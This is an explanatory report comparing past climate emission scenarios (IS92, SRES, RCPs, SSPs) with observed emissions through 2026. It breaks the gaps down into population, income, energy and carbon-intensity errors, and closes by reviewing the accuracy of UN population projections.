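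All the SRES scenarios assumed that energy intensity and carbon intensity would keep falling. After 2000 both stopped falling, while population and income kept growing. Emissions grew fastest in fast-developing economies, especially China. Developing countries produced 41% of global emissions in 2004 but 73% of that year's growth.

A1FI has the highest emissions of the six scenarios in 2100, but the A1B marker grows faster at the start, so A1FI is not the best comparison for these years. In the IPCC's published tables, emissions rise from 6.9 GtC in 2000 to about 8.7 GtC in 2010 under A1FI, or 2.3% a year, and to 9.7 GtC under A1B, or 3.4% a year. The growth that Raupach and colleagues measured was faster than A1FI's but slightly slower than A1B's.

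In *Misrepresentation of the IPCC CO2 emission scenarios* (2010), Manning, Edmonds and colleagues made a related objection, that some comparisons used averages across subgroups of SRES scenarios. These averages cover a narrower range than the individual scenarios, so actual emissions can exceed every average while staying below several scenarios. They argued that recent emissions were still within the SRES range when compared with the marker scenarios. The 18 authors were hardly neutral, since they included Nakicenovic and Swart, who edited the SRES report, but they were right about the effect of averaging.

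Pedersen and colleagues cited the same paper to argue more broadly that a few unusual years are poor evidence against a long-term scenario. After four years, growth of 3.2% a year instead of 2.3% makes emissions only 3.5% higher. Raupach and colleagues noted a larger difference within CDIAC's own data, where the global total was 4–5% above the sum of the national figures because the two cover different sources.

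A constant difference in coverage does not distort growth rates, though, and both data sets showed the same jump. The speed-up was real and continued for another eight years, so people who worried that the scenarios were too low were responding to a sustained change.

The same concern then arose about the next set, the RCPs. Pedersen and colleagues listed *The challenge to keep global warming below 2°C*, a 2013 paper by Glen Peters and colleagues, among those that questioned whether the top of the RCP range was too low. In RCP8.5, the highest of the four scenarios, fossil emissions rise by about 2.6% a year from 2010 to 2020, the same rate at which actual emissions had been growing since 1999. Anyone who expected that growth to continue had good reason to see RCP8.5 as an ordinary future, with no scenario above it. But 2013 was the first year of a period of slower growth.

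### Four scenario sets over three decades

Two papers, with data up to 2017 and 2018, made the broadest comparison. *Variability in historical emissions trends suggests a need for a wide range* (Pedersen, van Vuuren and colleagues, 2020) covered emissions. The 2021 assessment by Pedersen and colleagues added population, GDP and energy. Van Vuuren and Swart, who both helped to build earlier scenario sets, co-wrote both papers.

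The comparison uses growth rates, calculated from the first and last values of each series, because the scenario sets start from different values even for the same year. It covers SA90, IS92, SRES and the SSP baselines, plus the RCPs for emissions.

Emissions rose from 6.2 GtC in 1990 to 10 GtC in 2018, or 1.7% a year. That is a rise of about 60%. (The 2020 paper gives 40%, which does not fit its own figures.) But emissions hardly ever grew at 1.7% for long:

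| Years | Average growth, % a year |
|---|---|
| 1992–1998 | 0.6 |
| 1999–2012 | 2.6 |
| 2013–2018 | 0.8 |

Total global emissions stayed close to the medium scenarios over the whole period. The best matches were the highest SA90 scenario, IS92a, RCP4.5 and SSP2, and the closest SRES scenario was B1, the sustainability scenario. SSP1-2.6, which assumes strong climate policy, also matched, but the version used in CMIP6 starts only in 2015, so four years of agreement mean very little.

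SA90 is the only set whose range does not contain actual emissions, which slightly exceeded its highest scenario. Emissions in that scenario grow by 1.7% a year from 1985 to 2020, while actual emissions grew by 1.8%. This happened because SA90 had no scenario with very high growth. Later sets added high-emission scenarios, and actual emissions have not exceeded them.

Researchers reached different conclusions because they covered different mixes of slow and fast emissions growth. Raupach and colleagues compared the scenarios with emissions after 2000, using only years from the fast period. Pedersen and colleagues covered the fast period and the slow ones on either side of it, and found emissions in the middle of the ranges. Burgess and colleagues, who found that emissions had grown more slowly than most baselines, covered 2005 to 2017, including about five slow years. The modellers who produced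 those baselines had also recently seen emissions grow very fast.

The scenario builders were no better than their critics at spotting changes in the rate of emissions growth. SRES appeared in 2000, just as emissions began to grow faster. That fast growth ended while researchers were still developing the SSPs, and by 2018 actual emissions growth since 2005 was at the low end of the SSP baselines. Pedersen and colleagues pointed out that the favoured scenario also changed. It was IS92a in the 1990s, while RCP8.5 could have been a reasonable best guess between 2007 and 2013.

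Pedersen and colleagues concluded that researchers should keep using a wide range of scenarios, including RCP8.5 as an unlikely case with a high impact. The history supports caution about best guesses, but it gives less support to any particular upper limit, since any wide enough range would have contained actual emissions. Pedersen and colleagues also found that cumulative emissions since 2005 were close to those in the high scenarios, and this became part of the dispute over RCP8.5.

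### Energy and the other drivers

Emissions closely followed energy use. Pedersen and colleagues found that total and fossil primary energy (the energy in fuels and other sources before conversion into electricity or petrol) both grew by 1.74% a year from 1990 to 2017, while CO2 emissions grew by 1.70% a year. Fossil fuels supplied about 82% of primary energy in both 1990 and 2017.

GDP growth rose and fell with emissions growth until about 1993, then stayed fairly steady while emissions sped up and slowed down. Population growth declined throughout and did not match these swings. Financial crises had no lasting effect on emissions, and the slowdown from 2013 to 2016 was the first without a crisis. Pedersen and colleagues suggested that it might have been caused by new climate policies, cheaper renewable energy and the spread of fracking, which made gas more plentiful. They did not try to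 separate the effects of these three.

At the global level, the scenarios mostly matched what happened to these drivers. Observed growth in energy and GDP was close to the medium IS92 scenarios and the SRES sustainability scenarios. The main exception was the SSP baselines, in all of which GDP grew faster than it actually did from 2005 to 2017.

The 2021 paper is not a reliable source for the SSP population figures. It reports observed population growth as above the range of the SSP baselines in two places and below it in another, and only a comparison with the population counts can show which is right. It also contradicts itself on regional GDP: the results section describes the SSP baselines as too high for developing countries and too low for the OECD, but the conclusions state the reverse.

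The early sets did badly on non-fossil energy, which includes nuclear power, hydropower, biomass, wind and solar:

| Set | Years observed | Projected growth, % a year | Observed growth, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| IS92 | 1990–2017 | 2.8–4.9 | 1.7 |
| SRES | 1990–2017 | 1.7–3.9 | 1.7 |
| SSP baselines | 2005–2017 | 0.8–2.7 | 1.8 |

Every IS92 scenario overestimated non-fossil energy supply. Even the slowest growth rate among them, 2.8% a year, would have made supply a third larger by 2017 than it was. The actual figure was at the very bottom of the SRES range. Nuclear power accounted for a large part of the gap, since it supplied less than most scenarios projected. The overestimate of total non-fossil energy up to 2017 may surprise readers who have heard only that modellers underestimated renewables.

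The size of the miss is uncertain, because the data sets use different methods of counting energy. Hydropower can be counted as the electricity generated or as the fuel a power station would have burned to generate it, which is about three times as much energy. IS92's figure for hydropower in 1990 is three times the IEA's, probably for this reason. Pedersen and colleagues converted the SSP nuclear figures to the IEA's method but left IS92 and SRES as they were, because they could not be sure which method the original modellers had used.

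IS92 also has no biomass in 1990, while the observed total includes it. Much of that biomass is wood and other traditional fuel, whose use grows slowly. Van Vuuren and O'Neill found the same effect in SRES, where the A2 marker leaves out traditional fuels and therefore shows faster energy growth in poor regions. Some of the IS92 error probably comes from this difference in definitions.

### Regional errors that cancelled out

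A scenario can match the global total because its regional errors cancel out. The B2 marker is a good example in the energy figures that Van Vuuren and O'Neill collected for the 1990s. The table shows the change in yearly primary energy use from 1990 to 2000, in exajoules (EJ).

| Region | B2 marker | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | +21 | +29 |
| Former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe | −8 | −20 |
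| Asia | +29 | +29 |
| Africa, Latin America and Middle East | +14 | +17 |
| World | +56 | +55 |

B2's world total is almost exactly right because its regional errors offset each other. It projected less than half of the collapse in energy use in the former Soviet bloc, but also too little growth in the OECD and in Africa, Latin America and the Middle East.

Pedersen and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale when they compared emissions from the rich countries of the OECD with those from everyone else. From 1990 to 2017, non-OECD emissions grew faster than the IS92 and SRES scenarios projected. OECD emissions were at the low end of the IS92 range and grew more slowly than in any SRES scenario. Compared with the SSP baselines, which start in 2005, non-OECD growth was near the top of the range and OECD growth was below it. IS92a matched the global total well but was much less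 accurate for the regions.

Non-OECD emissions were closest to the scenarios of rapid growth or regional competition, while OECD emissions were closest to the sustainability scenarios, a combination that no single storyline has.

Some of this cancellation happened because industry moved between regions. When a factory moves from Germany to China, its emissions count towards the non-OECD total instead of the OECD total. A scenario that leaves out the move will be too high for the OECD and too low for the non-OECD region, but its global total will be barely affected. The scenarios count emissions where they occur and do not explicitly cover trade in goods other than energy.

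Pedersen and colleagues found that OECD emissions closely followed the medium-high and high scenarios when counted by where goods are consumed. This suggests that moving production abroad explains much of the OECD shortfall. They did not call it the main cause of the fast growth elsewhere, because developing economies might have grown faster than expected and the scenarios contain too little about trade to tell.

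A tonne of CO2 has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, so a correct total is useful even if the regional figures are wrong. But regional errors that cancel out at first may not keep doing so. Suppose two regions each emit 100 units. A scenario has both growing by 1.5% a year, but one actually grows by 0.3% and the other by 2.4%. After 25 years, the scenario's total is 290 and the actual total is 289. If the same growth rates continue, actual emissions are 5% above the scenario after 50 years and 36% above it after 100, because the faster-growing region makes up more and more of the total.

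Emissions growth outside the OECD has slowed. According to the Global Carbon Project, which publishes a yearly CO2 budget, non-OECD emissions grew by nearly 4.6% a year from 2005 to 2014 and by just over 2% a year in the following decade. China's growth rate fell from 6.7% to nearly 2.5% over the same periods. OECD emissions peaked around 2005 and fell by about 1.5% a year from 2015 to 2024. The OECD shortfall therefore continued, while the fast growth elsewhere that had offset it slowed. This explains much of the global total's drift from the middle of the range towards the bottom of the baselines.

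### Where emissions stand in 2026

Fossil emissions rose by 1.1% in 2024, according to Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026). *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) estimated a rise of 0.7% in 2025. For 2026, the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects a fall of 0.4%, to 38.2 GtCO2, but the uncertainty range is −1.5% to +0.6%, so a rise is also possible.

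The fall is partly a result of the Iran conflict and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which disrupted oil supplies and are the main reason oil emissions are set to drop by 1.9%. Coal emissions are set to rise by 0.6%. China, the US and the EU are all on course to emit less, and India 4.4% more. Glen Peters, commenting on the new budget, warned that a one-year drop is not a peak unless structural change drives it.

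The slowdown began before the conflict. Total CO2 emissions, which also include deforestation and other land use, grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, down from 1.7% a year over the decade before. Falling land-use emissions account for some of that difference.

The table compares 2026 emissions with the main SRES, RCP and SSP paths, in GtCO2 a year. The scenario figures are straight-line estimates between each scenario's published values for 2020 and 2030. The SRES and RCP rows cover fossil fuels and industry. The SSP row covers total CO2 for the five scenarios that the IPCC's 2021 report used most.

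| Set | Actual, 2026 | Paths above it | Paths below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRES | 38 | A1B 49, A1FI 49, A2 46, A1T 42, B1 39 | B2 36 |
| RCPs | 38 | RCP8.5 47, RCP4.5 39 | RCP6.0 35, RCP2.6 29 |
| SSPs | 43 | SSP5-8.5 51, SSP3-7.0 50 | SSP2-4.5 42, SSP1-2.6 37, SSP1-1.9 30 |

Emissions are now lower than in five of the six SRES scenarios, including A1FI, which they seemed to be overtaking in 2005. They are about 20% below RCP8.5 and nearly level with RCP4.5. RCP6.0 is lower than RCP4.5 for now because most of its growth comes later. The Global Carbon Project subtracts the CO2 that hardened cement reabsorbs, and the older scenarios do not. The difference is less than 1 GtCO2, which is enough to make emissions level with RCP4.5 but does not change the other comparisons.

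Of the SSPs, SSP2-4.5 is the closest to actual emissions. Ryan Katz-Rosene, who writes the newsletter The Trade Off, reached the same conclusion from the Global Carbon Project's chart in *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before* (2026). The two highest SSPs are about 7 GtCO2 above actual emissions, a gap larger than the yearly emissions of the United States.

Emissions are also well above the lowest scenarios. Fossil emissions are about 30% above RCP2.6, and total emissions are almost 50% above SSP1-1.9. The reason for the gap is different here, because these scenarios show what it would take to meet a climate target, and governments did not do it. The gap still matters to anyone using the scenarios, because a path that needed emissions to start falling steeply in 2020 is no longer available. For the same reason, even the lowest CMIP7 scenario overshoots 1.5°C.

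If fossil emissions stay flat, they will also fall below the SRES range. B2, currently the lowest of the six scenarios, grows by about 1.2% a year in the 2020s and would exceed 38 GtCO2 by the mid-2030s. The whole range would then be too high, about 30 years after SRES seemed too low, though the climate policies it had to exclude may partly explain the change.

Katz-Rosene noticed that emissions are slightly above all the main CMIP7 paths, even High. This probably has more to do with revisions to the data than with the scenarios. The designers matched their paths to data up to 2023, and the 2026 budget has since raised its estimates of past fossil emissions by around 0.3 GtCO2 a year. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) attributes most of that revision to new research on how much CO2 cement reabsorbs. Peat fires in south-east Asia, linked to a strong El Niño,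 also increased land-use emissions this year. The gaps are tiny, and Katz-Rosene points out that emissions are currently about as close to the Low-to-Negative scenario as they are to High.

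## Which drivers caused the gap: population, income, energy and carbon

Emissions were in the middle of the older scenario ranges but are near the bottom of the newer baselines. The modellers may have expected too many people, too much income, too much energy use per dollar or too much CO2 per unit of energy. Researchers can use the Kaya identity to separate these explanations.

### The calculation

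The growth errors of the four factors (projected minus observed growth) add up to the error in emissions growth. Energy intensity and carbon intensity usually fall, so a positive error there means that the modellers expected too slow a fall. The figures in this example are invented:

| Growth, % a year | Projected | Observed | Growth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |
| Income per person | 2.5 | 1.7 | +0.8 |
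| Energy intensity | −1.2 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Carbon intensity | 0.0 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| CO2 emissions | 2.4 | 1.6 | +0.8 |

Income accounts for the whole gap here, because the three small errors cancel out.

If the same scenario had energy intensity falling by 2.0% a year instead of 1.2%, projected emissions growth would be 1.1 + 2.5 − 2.0 + 0.0 = 1.6%, exactly the observed figure. Anyone who checked only emissions would find no error, even though income growth would still be 0.8 points too high and energy intensity would fall 0.9 points too fast.

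The errors in income and energy intensity may be a single error in GDP, since GDP appears in both factors. Adding the two rows cancels GDP and leaves growth in energy use per person. In the altered scenario, energy use per person grows 0.5% a year, against an observed 0.6%, so the modellers got energy demand nearly right and only GDP wrong. In the original scenario it grows 1.3% a year, so the extra income came with extra energy demand.

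### The intensity surprise of the 2000s

The first big argument about drivers concerned energy and carbon intensity, which stopped falling after 2000. In *Dangerous assumptions*, a commentary in *Nature*, Pielke, Wigley and Green (2008) asked how much the SRES scenarios relied on both falling without climate policy.

The calculation starts with a "frozen technology" baseline, which uses a scenario's population and income up to 2100 but holds energy and carbon intensity at their 1990 levels. The baseline's total emissions, minus the amount that would let CO2 level off at about 500 parts per million, give the decarbonisation needed over the century. The scenario already includes part of this, because the modellers assumed that technology would improve anyway, and climate policy has to provide the rest.

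The total for the median reference scenario in the IPCC's 2007 report was 2,011 GtC. The scenario already included 77% of that, about 1,550 GtC, or more than 150 years of fossil emissions at the 2018 rate. The share already included ranged from 57% to 96% across the main SRES scenarios.

Building a large share of the improvements into the scenarios is a mistake only if those improvements don't happen, and Pielke and colleagues had some early evidence that they weren't happening. All the SRES scenarios had energy intensity falling between 2000 and 2010, and most had carbon intensity falling too, but both rose from 2000 to 2005. Pielke and colleagues concluded that the IPCC had seriously underestimated the technological challenge.

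*Nature* printed five replies to Pielke and colleagues. Ottmar Edenhofer and three colleagues at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research replied that technology would almost certainly not stop improving. Energy intensity had fallen by 1.1% a year over the previous three decades, faster than the 0.6% a year assumed in three quarters of the energy scenarios the IPCC had assessed. Faster progress had made up for earlier slowdowns.

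Christopher Field of the Carnegie Institution agreed that the scenarios contained a lot of automatic improvement, but thought this was neither hidden nor unreasonable after decades of steady gains. He also agreed that the trend had broken in 2000, and said it might or might not stay broken. Joseph Romm of the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, objected to calling the improvement spontaneous, because SRES excluded climate policies but allowed policies on efficiency and cleaner energy, so governments would still be responsible for many of the cuts.

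Vaclav Smil of the University of Manitoba thought the situation was even worse than Pielke and colleagues described. He argued that for nearly 150 years efficiency gains have led people to use more energy, and that no country can replace its energy system within a generation. The economists Richard Richels, Richard Tol and Gary Yohe accepted that the optimistic assumptions made emission cuts look too cheap. They wanted analysts to redo the scenarios every five to ten years, partly to make it easier to tell automatic improvement from the effects of policy.

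Most of this dispute depended on whether 2000–2005 was a temporary deviation. Pretis and Roser (2017), in *Carbon dioxide emission-intensity in climate projections*, had data for the whole decade. They examined fossil CO2 emissions per unit of GDP, which reflects both energy intensity and carbon intensity. This measure fell by 1.66% a year in the 1990s, faster than in five of the six IS92 scenarios. In the 2000s it rose by 0.37% a year, while every main IS92 and SRES scenario projected a fall of between 0.1% and 1.75% a year. Only two of the 39 SRES scenarios they examined projected a faster rise than the actual one. The opposite errors of the two decades only partly offset each other. IS92a projected a fall of 1.17% a year throughout, but the actual fall averaged about 0.65% a year over the 20 years.

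Pielke and colleagues were therefore right about the decade, but stalled technology was not the whole reason. CO2 per unit of GDP fell in both China and Russia during the 2000s. The world average rose largely because economies that emit a lot per dollar became a bigger part of the world economy. Pretis and Roser wrote each country's contribution to the change in the world figure as:

contribution = (country's CO2 per GDP ÷ world CO2 per GDP) × (change in its share of world GDP + growth of its CO2 per GDP × its new share)

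In an invented world with two countries, the rich one has a GDP of 90 and emits 0.3 units of CO2 per unit of GDP, and the poor one has a GDP of 10 and emits 1.5 units of CO2 per unit of GDP. World emissions are 27 + 15 = 42, or 0.42 per unit of GDP. Ten years later, the rich country's GDP is 108 and the poor country's is 25, and their emissions per unit of GDP have fallen to 0.27 and 1.3. The world figure has risen 10% to 0.46, even though both countries' figures fell. By the formula, the poor country adds 22 percentage points to the change and the rich one subtracts 12.

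Pretis and Roser applied the formula to the real data and found that China, Russia and the rest of Asia accounted for most of the gap between SRES and reality, mainly because their economies grew faster than SRES had projected. They first had to split the regional SRES figures among individual countries, but two ways of doing this gave the same overall result. A global Kaya breakdown would show this gap as an error in energy and carbon intensity, although a large part of it was an income error in a few countries.

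Energy intensity later began falling again, as Edenhofer and colleagues had expected. According to the National Center for Energy Analytics' *Kaya analysis of global carbon dioxide emissions*, falling energy intensity offset 12.4 tonnes of CO2 between 1990 and 2024 for every tonne offset by a switch to cleaner energy. The energy supply became only slightly cleaner over those 34 years.

### Slower income growth after 2005

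Burgess and colleagues, including Pielke, applied the breakdown to newer scenarios to explain why emissions had grown more slowly than in 83% of the baselines in the database behind the IPCC's 2014 report and 73% of those in the SSP database. They compared both sets with International Energy Agency data for 2005 to 2017. The 2014 baselines were particularly high as a group, with median emissions closer to RCP8.5 than to any of the other three RCPs.

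The 2014 database reports GDP at market exchange rates and the SSP database at purchasing power parity, so Burgess and colleagues compared each with observed GDP in the same unit. Mixing the units would have introduced an error, because world GDP grew faster from 1990 to 2018 at purchasing power parity (3.4% a year) than at market exchange rates (2.8%), as Pedersen and colleagues calculated.

The gap came mainly from income per person, which grew too fast in every SSP baseline in every region, and in most of the 2014 baselines in every region except Asia. Projected population was close to what happened, although the baselines covered only a narrow range. Projected energy intensity matched the observed global trend, and carbon intensity was slightly too high.

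The baselines got energy intensity about right but projected too much income, so they also projected too much energy use. This supports the conclusion that slower-than-projected income growth explains most of the emissions gap, but only in an accounting sense. If the world economy had grown as fast as projected, companies might have replaced old equipment sooner, which would have changed energy intensity.

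The global match in energy intensity hides regional errors that offset each other:

| Region | Income growth in the baselines | Energy intensity growth | Income error without 2008–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Too high | Too high | Nearly gone |
| Former Soviet bloc | Too high | No bias noted | Much smaller |
| Asia | Too high in the SSPs only | Too low | Little changed |
| Latin America | Too high | Too low | Little changed |
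| Middle East and Africa | Too high | Too low | Little changed |

Burgess and colleagues suggested that part of the energy intensity pattern came from heavy industry moving out of rich countries.

The last column comes from a rerun that left out 2008 and 2009 to test how much of the income error was due to the financial crisis. In the developing regions, the errors were roughly 1 to 3 percentage points a year, too large for one recession to explain, and arose mostly in other years. Over 12 years, errors of that size leave projected income 13% to 43% above actual income.

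Leaving out the crisis helps identify the cause of an error but makes the test too lenient. Modellers cannot be expected to predict the year of a crash, but several will occur over a century, and a scenario's average growth rate should allow for them. Recessions can also change a country's emissions permanently. *Most industrialised countries have peaked carbon dioxide emissions during economic crises* applies the Kaya breakdown to a large sample of countries before and after each major crisis, and the title gives its main result. Pedersen and colleagues saw no lasting effect of financial crises on global emissions. Both findings can be true because most of the growth in global emissions since 1990 has come from developing countries.

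### The expected gap to 2040

Burgess and colleagues had no observations for the years after 2020, so they compared the baselines with the energy industry's outlooks. Even before the pandemic, the reference outlooks from BP, ExxonMobil, the US Energy Information Administration and the International Energy Agency projected energy emissions below every baseline in both databases by 2040.

Carbon intensity is an important reason for this later gap. In every SSP baseline it grows faster, or falls more slowly, than in the agency's two main scenarios, one of which assumes only policies already in force. Most of the difference is due to coal use, which grows in the high baselines and declines in the agency's outlook.

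Income grows much faster in SSP1 and SSP5 than in the agency's outlook, and much more slowly in SSP3. In SSP1 and SSP3, the difference in energy intensity offsets the difference in income, so energy use per person grows about as fast as in the agency's outlook.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the one for 2005–2017 because it compares one projection with another. It also cannot reveal an income error, because the agency takes its income figures from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), whose forecasts also supplied the early years of the SSPs. Burgess and colleagues called the agreement on income "neither surprising nor illuminating".

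### What catching up would take

If incomes had simply started late, they could still reach the projected level later in the century. In the catch-up formula of Burgess and colleagues, the growth required from 2020 to 2040 is:

required growth = projected growth for 2020–2040 + 0.75 × growth error

In the invented table, the income index starts at 100 in 2005. The scenario grows at 2.5% a year and reaches 145 in 2020, while actual income grows at 1.7% a year and reaches 129. If the scenario then grows at 2.0% a year, it reaches 217 in 2040. To catch up by then, actual income has to grow by 2.0 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 2.6% a year for 20 years, about 50% faster than in the previous 15. If the deadline is 2100 and the scenario keeps growing at 2.0%, the 0.75 becomes 3/16 and actual income has to grow by 2.15% a year.

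Burgess and colleagues calculated the required growth rates in three ways. One assumed that the 2005–2017 growth rate continued to 2020, one added the IMF's April 2020 forecast of the pandemic slump, and one doubled that slump. They compared the required rates with the baselines' growth rates and with the range macroeconomists gave in a survey by Christensen and colleagues (2018).

In Latin America, the former Soviet bloc, and the Middle East and Africa, catching up by 2040 would take growth at or above the top of those ranges. In the OECD and Asia it would take faster growth than the average projection, but the ranges overlap a good deal even with the doubled slump. For catching up by 2100, the ranges overlap in every region, and some of the surveyed economists expected growth fast enough to overtake the highest baseline. Burgess and colleagues argued that catching up by 2040 was unlikely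 and that catching up by 2100 might be too. They added that a full recovery in income would not make the highest emissions paths plausible, because those paths also require a carbon intensity they considered implausible.

### How far to trust the breakdown

Comparing 12 observed years with 15 projected ones distorts the errors when projected growth is uneven. Suppose a scenario averages 2.5% a year to 2020 but grows by 2.0% a year in the first ten years and 3.5% in the last five. Its average up to 2017 is 2.25%, so the comparison overstates its error by 0.25 percentage points. If a scenario grows fast first and slowly later, the comparison understates its error. This could matter for the small errors in carbon intensity, but hardly for income errors of 1 to 3 percentage points. When Burgess and colleagues added the IMF's figures for 2018 to 2020, the income errors grew.

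The baselines leave out new climate policy. That omission can explain very little of a worldwide shortfall in income growth, but it may explain much of the error in carbon intensity and of the expected gap to 2040. Burgess and colleagues argued that other causes also lowered carbon intensity, such as solar power becoming cheaper than the modellers had assumed, but they did not measure how much each cause contributed.

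Nobody seems to have settled that question since. In *An assessment of current policy scenarios over the 21st century*, Hausfather credited both clean technology and climate policy, and added that the highest scenarios were never meant as the most likely outcome without policy. In *Exploring newly released estimates of current policy warming* (2025), Hausfather wrote that the relative roles of unrealistic old scenarios and real progress were still debated.

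Burgess and colleagues recommended updating scenarios more often, much as Richels, Tol and Yohe had in 2008. *Mitigation benchmarks from the 2025 community update of global emissions pathways* describes a new collection with planned annual releases. The collection contains more than 1,500 scenarios, all newer than those Burgess and colleagues tested. Only a minority of them fit the trends of 2015 to 2025.

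### Two papers with opposite headlines

Burgess and colleagues and Pedersen and colleagues published their papers within weeks of each other at the end of 2020. The University of Colorado Boulder titled its press release for the Burgess paper *Worst-case emissions projections are already off track*. Pedersen and colleagues, by contrast, reported that past trends were "quite consistent with medium scenarios in each series".

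| | Burgess and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 2005–2017 | 1990–2017, or 2018 for emissions |
| Scenarios | All baselines in the 2014 and SSP databases | Mainly the marker scenarios of four sets |
| Emissions | From energy | From fossil fuels and industry |
| Test | What share of scenarios outgrew reality, and by how much for each factor | Whether reality fell inside the range, and which scenario was closest |

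The two papers hardly disagree about the facts. For the SSP baselines from 2005 onwards, Pedersen and colleagues also found emissions near the bottom of the range and GDP growth below all of it. This comparison covers only a short stretch at the end of their 28-year record, which includes the fast growth of the 2000s, but it makes up half of the evidence in the other paper. Pedersen and colleagues noted that GDP growth does fit the SSP range when measured from 1990. But the SSPs project nothing before 2005, so the longer window only adds 15 years that cannot test them.

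The choice of test matters just as much. If emissions grew more slowly than in 83% of the baselines, they were still within the range and would pass the test that Pedersen and colleagues used. Their SRES result looks less favourable by the standard of Burgess and colleagues, because the closest SRES scenario was B1, which is in the lower half of that set.

The samples also count scenarios differently. A modelling team that submitted 20 baselines to the 2014 database counts 20 times in the 83%, while a marker scenario counts once, however many other runs share its storyline.

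The two groups disagree mainly about what researchers should do next. Burgess and colleagues wanted them to stop using RCP8.5, SSP3-7.0 and SSP5-8.5 as reference scenarios. Pedersen and colleagues considered the existing sets valid inputs for future work, and the baselines still useful as descriptions of a world without climate policy. The years since 2005 are the better guide for choosing a reference path for the next few decades, because they test the baselines that researchers were still using in 2020.

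Each paper came with a claim that later emissions have cast doubt on. According to the Colorado press release, the researchers thought that emissions might already have peaked, but total CO2 emissions are on course for a record in 2026. Pedersen and colleagues found "very little support" for the claim that the scenarios systematically overestimate global emissions, but by 2026 emissions were below five of the six main SRES scenarios.

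## Population projections compared with later counts

Modellers have projected population more accurately than any other driver. Population projections also have the longest record, because the United Nations has published them for the world since 1951 and demographers have checked many against later censuses.

### How a projection works

Demographers project populations with the cohort-component method. A cohort is a group of people born in the same period, and the components are births, deaths and migration. Keilman (1998), in *How Accurate Are the United Nations World Population Projections?*, described the UN's version, which starts from a country's population divided by sex and five-year age group. The demographers assume a death rate and a number of net migrants for each group, and birth rates for women of childbearing age. Five years later, the survivors of the 20–24 group, plus or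 minus migrants, become the 25–29 group, and the surviving newborns form the new 0–4 group. Sixteen of these steps take the projection from 2020 to 2100. The SSP demographers also divide each group into six levels of education, with separate birth, death and migration rates.

A population projection can be wrong only if the starting count or the assumed rates are wrong, because the arithmetic adds no error. In an invented example, a country has 100 million women in each of four age groups: 0–19, 20–39, 40–59 and 60–79. Nobody migrates, and everybody lives to 80. Demographers assume that each woman will have one daughter between the ages of 20 and 39, but women actually have 0.8 on average.

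| Years after start | Projected women (millions) | Actual women (millions) | Projection too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | 380 | 5% |
| 40 | 400 | 360 | 11% |
| 60 | 400 | 324 | 23% |
| 80 | 400 | 288 | 39% |

The fertility assumption is 25% too high from the start, but after 20 years the total is only 5% too high, because 300 million of the 380 million women were already alive when the projection began. After 40 years, the projection also includes daughters of the girls who were never born, so the error starts to compound.

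Real population growth has the same inertia. *World Population Prospects 2024*, the latest projections from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, attributes 79% of world population growth up to 2054 to today's young age structure. In a UN scenario where fertility falls very fast, described in Population Connection's *UN population scenarios*, the population still reaches 8.9 billion in 2050 but falls to just under 7 billion in 2100, compared with 10.2 billion in the UN's main projection.

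### The record of the UN projections

In 1958 the UN projected 6.28 billion people for the year 2000, which was 3.6% too high according to *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), a review of population forecasting by the US National Research Council. UN projections for 2000 made from 1958 onwards were all too high, by 2.8% on average and by 7% in the worst case, the 1968 projection. This was mainly because fertility in several countries fell faster than expected. Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) compared revisions since 1968 with newer population estimates and found that most were off by only 1% to 2%.

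Projections for single countries are much less accurate. The National Research Council found an average error of 4.8% after five years, ignoring whether projections were too high or too low. The error grew by about 2.5 percentage points every five years and reached 17% after 30. It was larger in developing regions, and was almost 25% after 25 years in the Middle East and North Africa, partly because of sudden flows of workers and refugees. After 20 years, projections were off by 19% for countries with under a million people and by 4% for those with over 100 million.

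The world total does better because errors in different countries partly cancel, and because a migrant who leaves one country arrives in another.

Some projection errors came from wrong estimates of the starting population. Nigeria's 1991 census counted 88 million people when demographers had expected 123 million, and the UN's first projections started with about 100 million too few people in China. The National Research Council estimated that such errors explained at least 60% of the bias in 5-year projections but only about 10% in 30-year ones.

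Keilman compared 12 UN projections made between 1951 and 1988 with data up to 1990. The table shows the average errors he found in the projected birth and death rates, in percentage points a year. A plus sign means the UN's figure was too high. The last column is the birth-rate error minus the death-rate error.

| Region | Birth rate | Death rate | Growth before migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | −0.01 | +0.23 | −0.24 |
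| Asia | +0.26 | +0.34 | −0.08 |
| Europe | +0.15 | −0.02 | +0.17 |
| Soviet Union | +0.09 | −0.15 | +0.24 |
| Northern America | +0.25 | +0.03 | +0.22 |
| Latin America | +0.33 | +0.08 | +0.25 |
| Oceania | +0.19 | +0.02 | +0.17 |
| World | +0.20 | +0.22 | −0.02 |

The UN projected too many births and too many deaths worldwide, and the two errors almost cancelled. A projection can therefore get the total population right even if its age structure is wrong. In 15-year projections for Europe and Northern America, the UN projected 12% too many children under five and 12% too few people over 80. *A comparative analysis of the accuracy of the United Nations population projections*, which covers six Southeast Asian countries, also found large errors in the numbers of the youngest and oldest people.

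The early projections weigh heavily in these averages because they had the most years to diverge from the later counts. Africa's large death-rate error comes entirely from the projection published in 1958. Keilman found that accuracy improved up to the 1980s, partly because the starting counts got better. The National Research Council compared projections over equal horizons and found only small gains after the 1970s.

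Nobody has yet tested a UN projection over 80 years, because the oldest is 75 years old and ran only to 1980. The best available guide to accuracy over that span is how much the UN revises its figures for 2100. In 2019 it projected 10.9 billion people in 2100, with the population still growing. In 2022 it projected a peak of about 10.4 billion in the mid-2080s.

### The stated ranges

For decades the UN published high and low variants alongside its main projection. It thought they bracketed the probable range, but Keilman objected that they differed only in fertility and ignored errors in mortality, migration and the starting count. The UN also didn't state how likely the population was to fall between them, so nobody could check whether later counts did so as often as expected.

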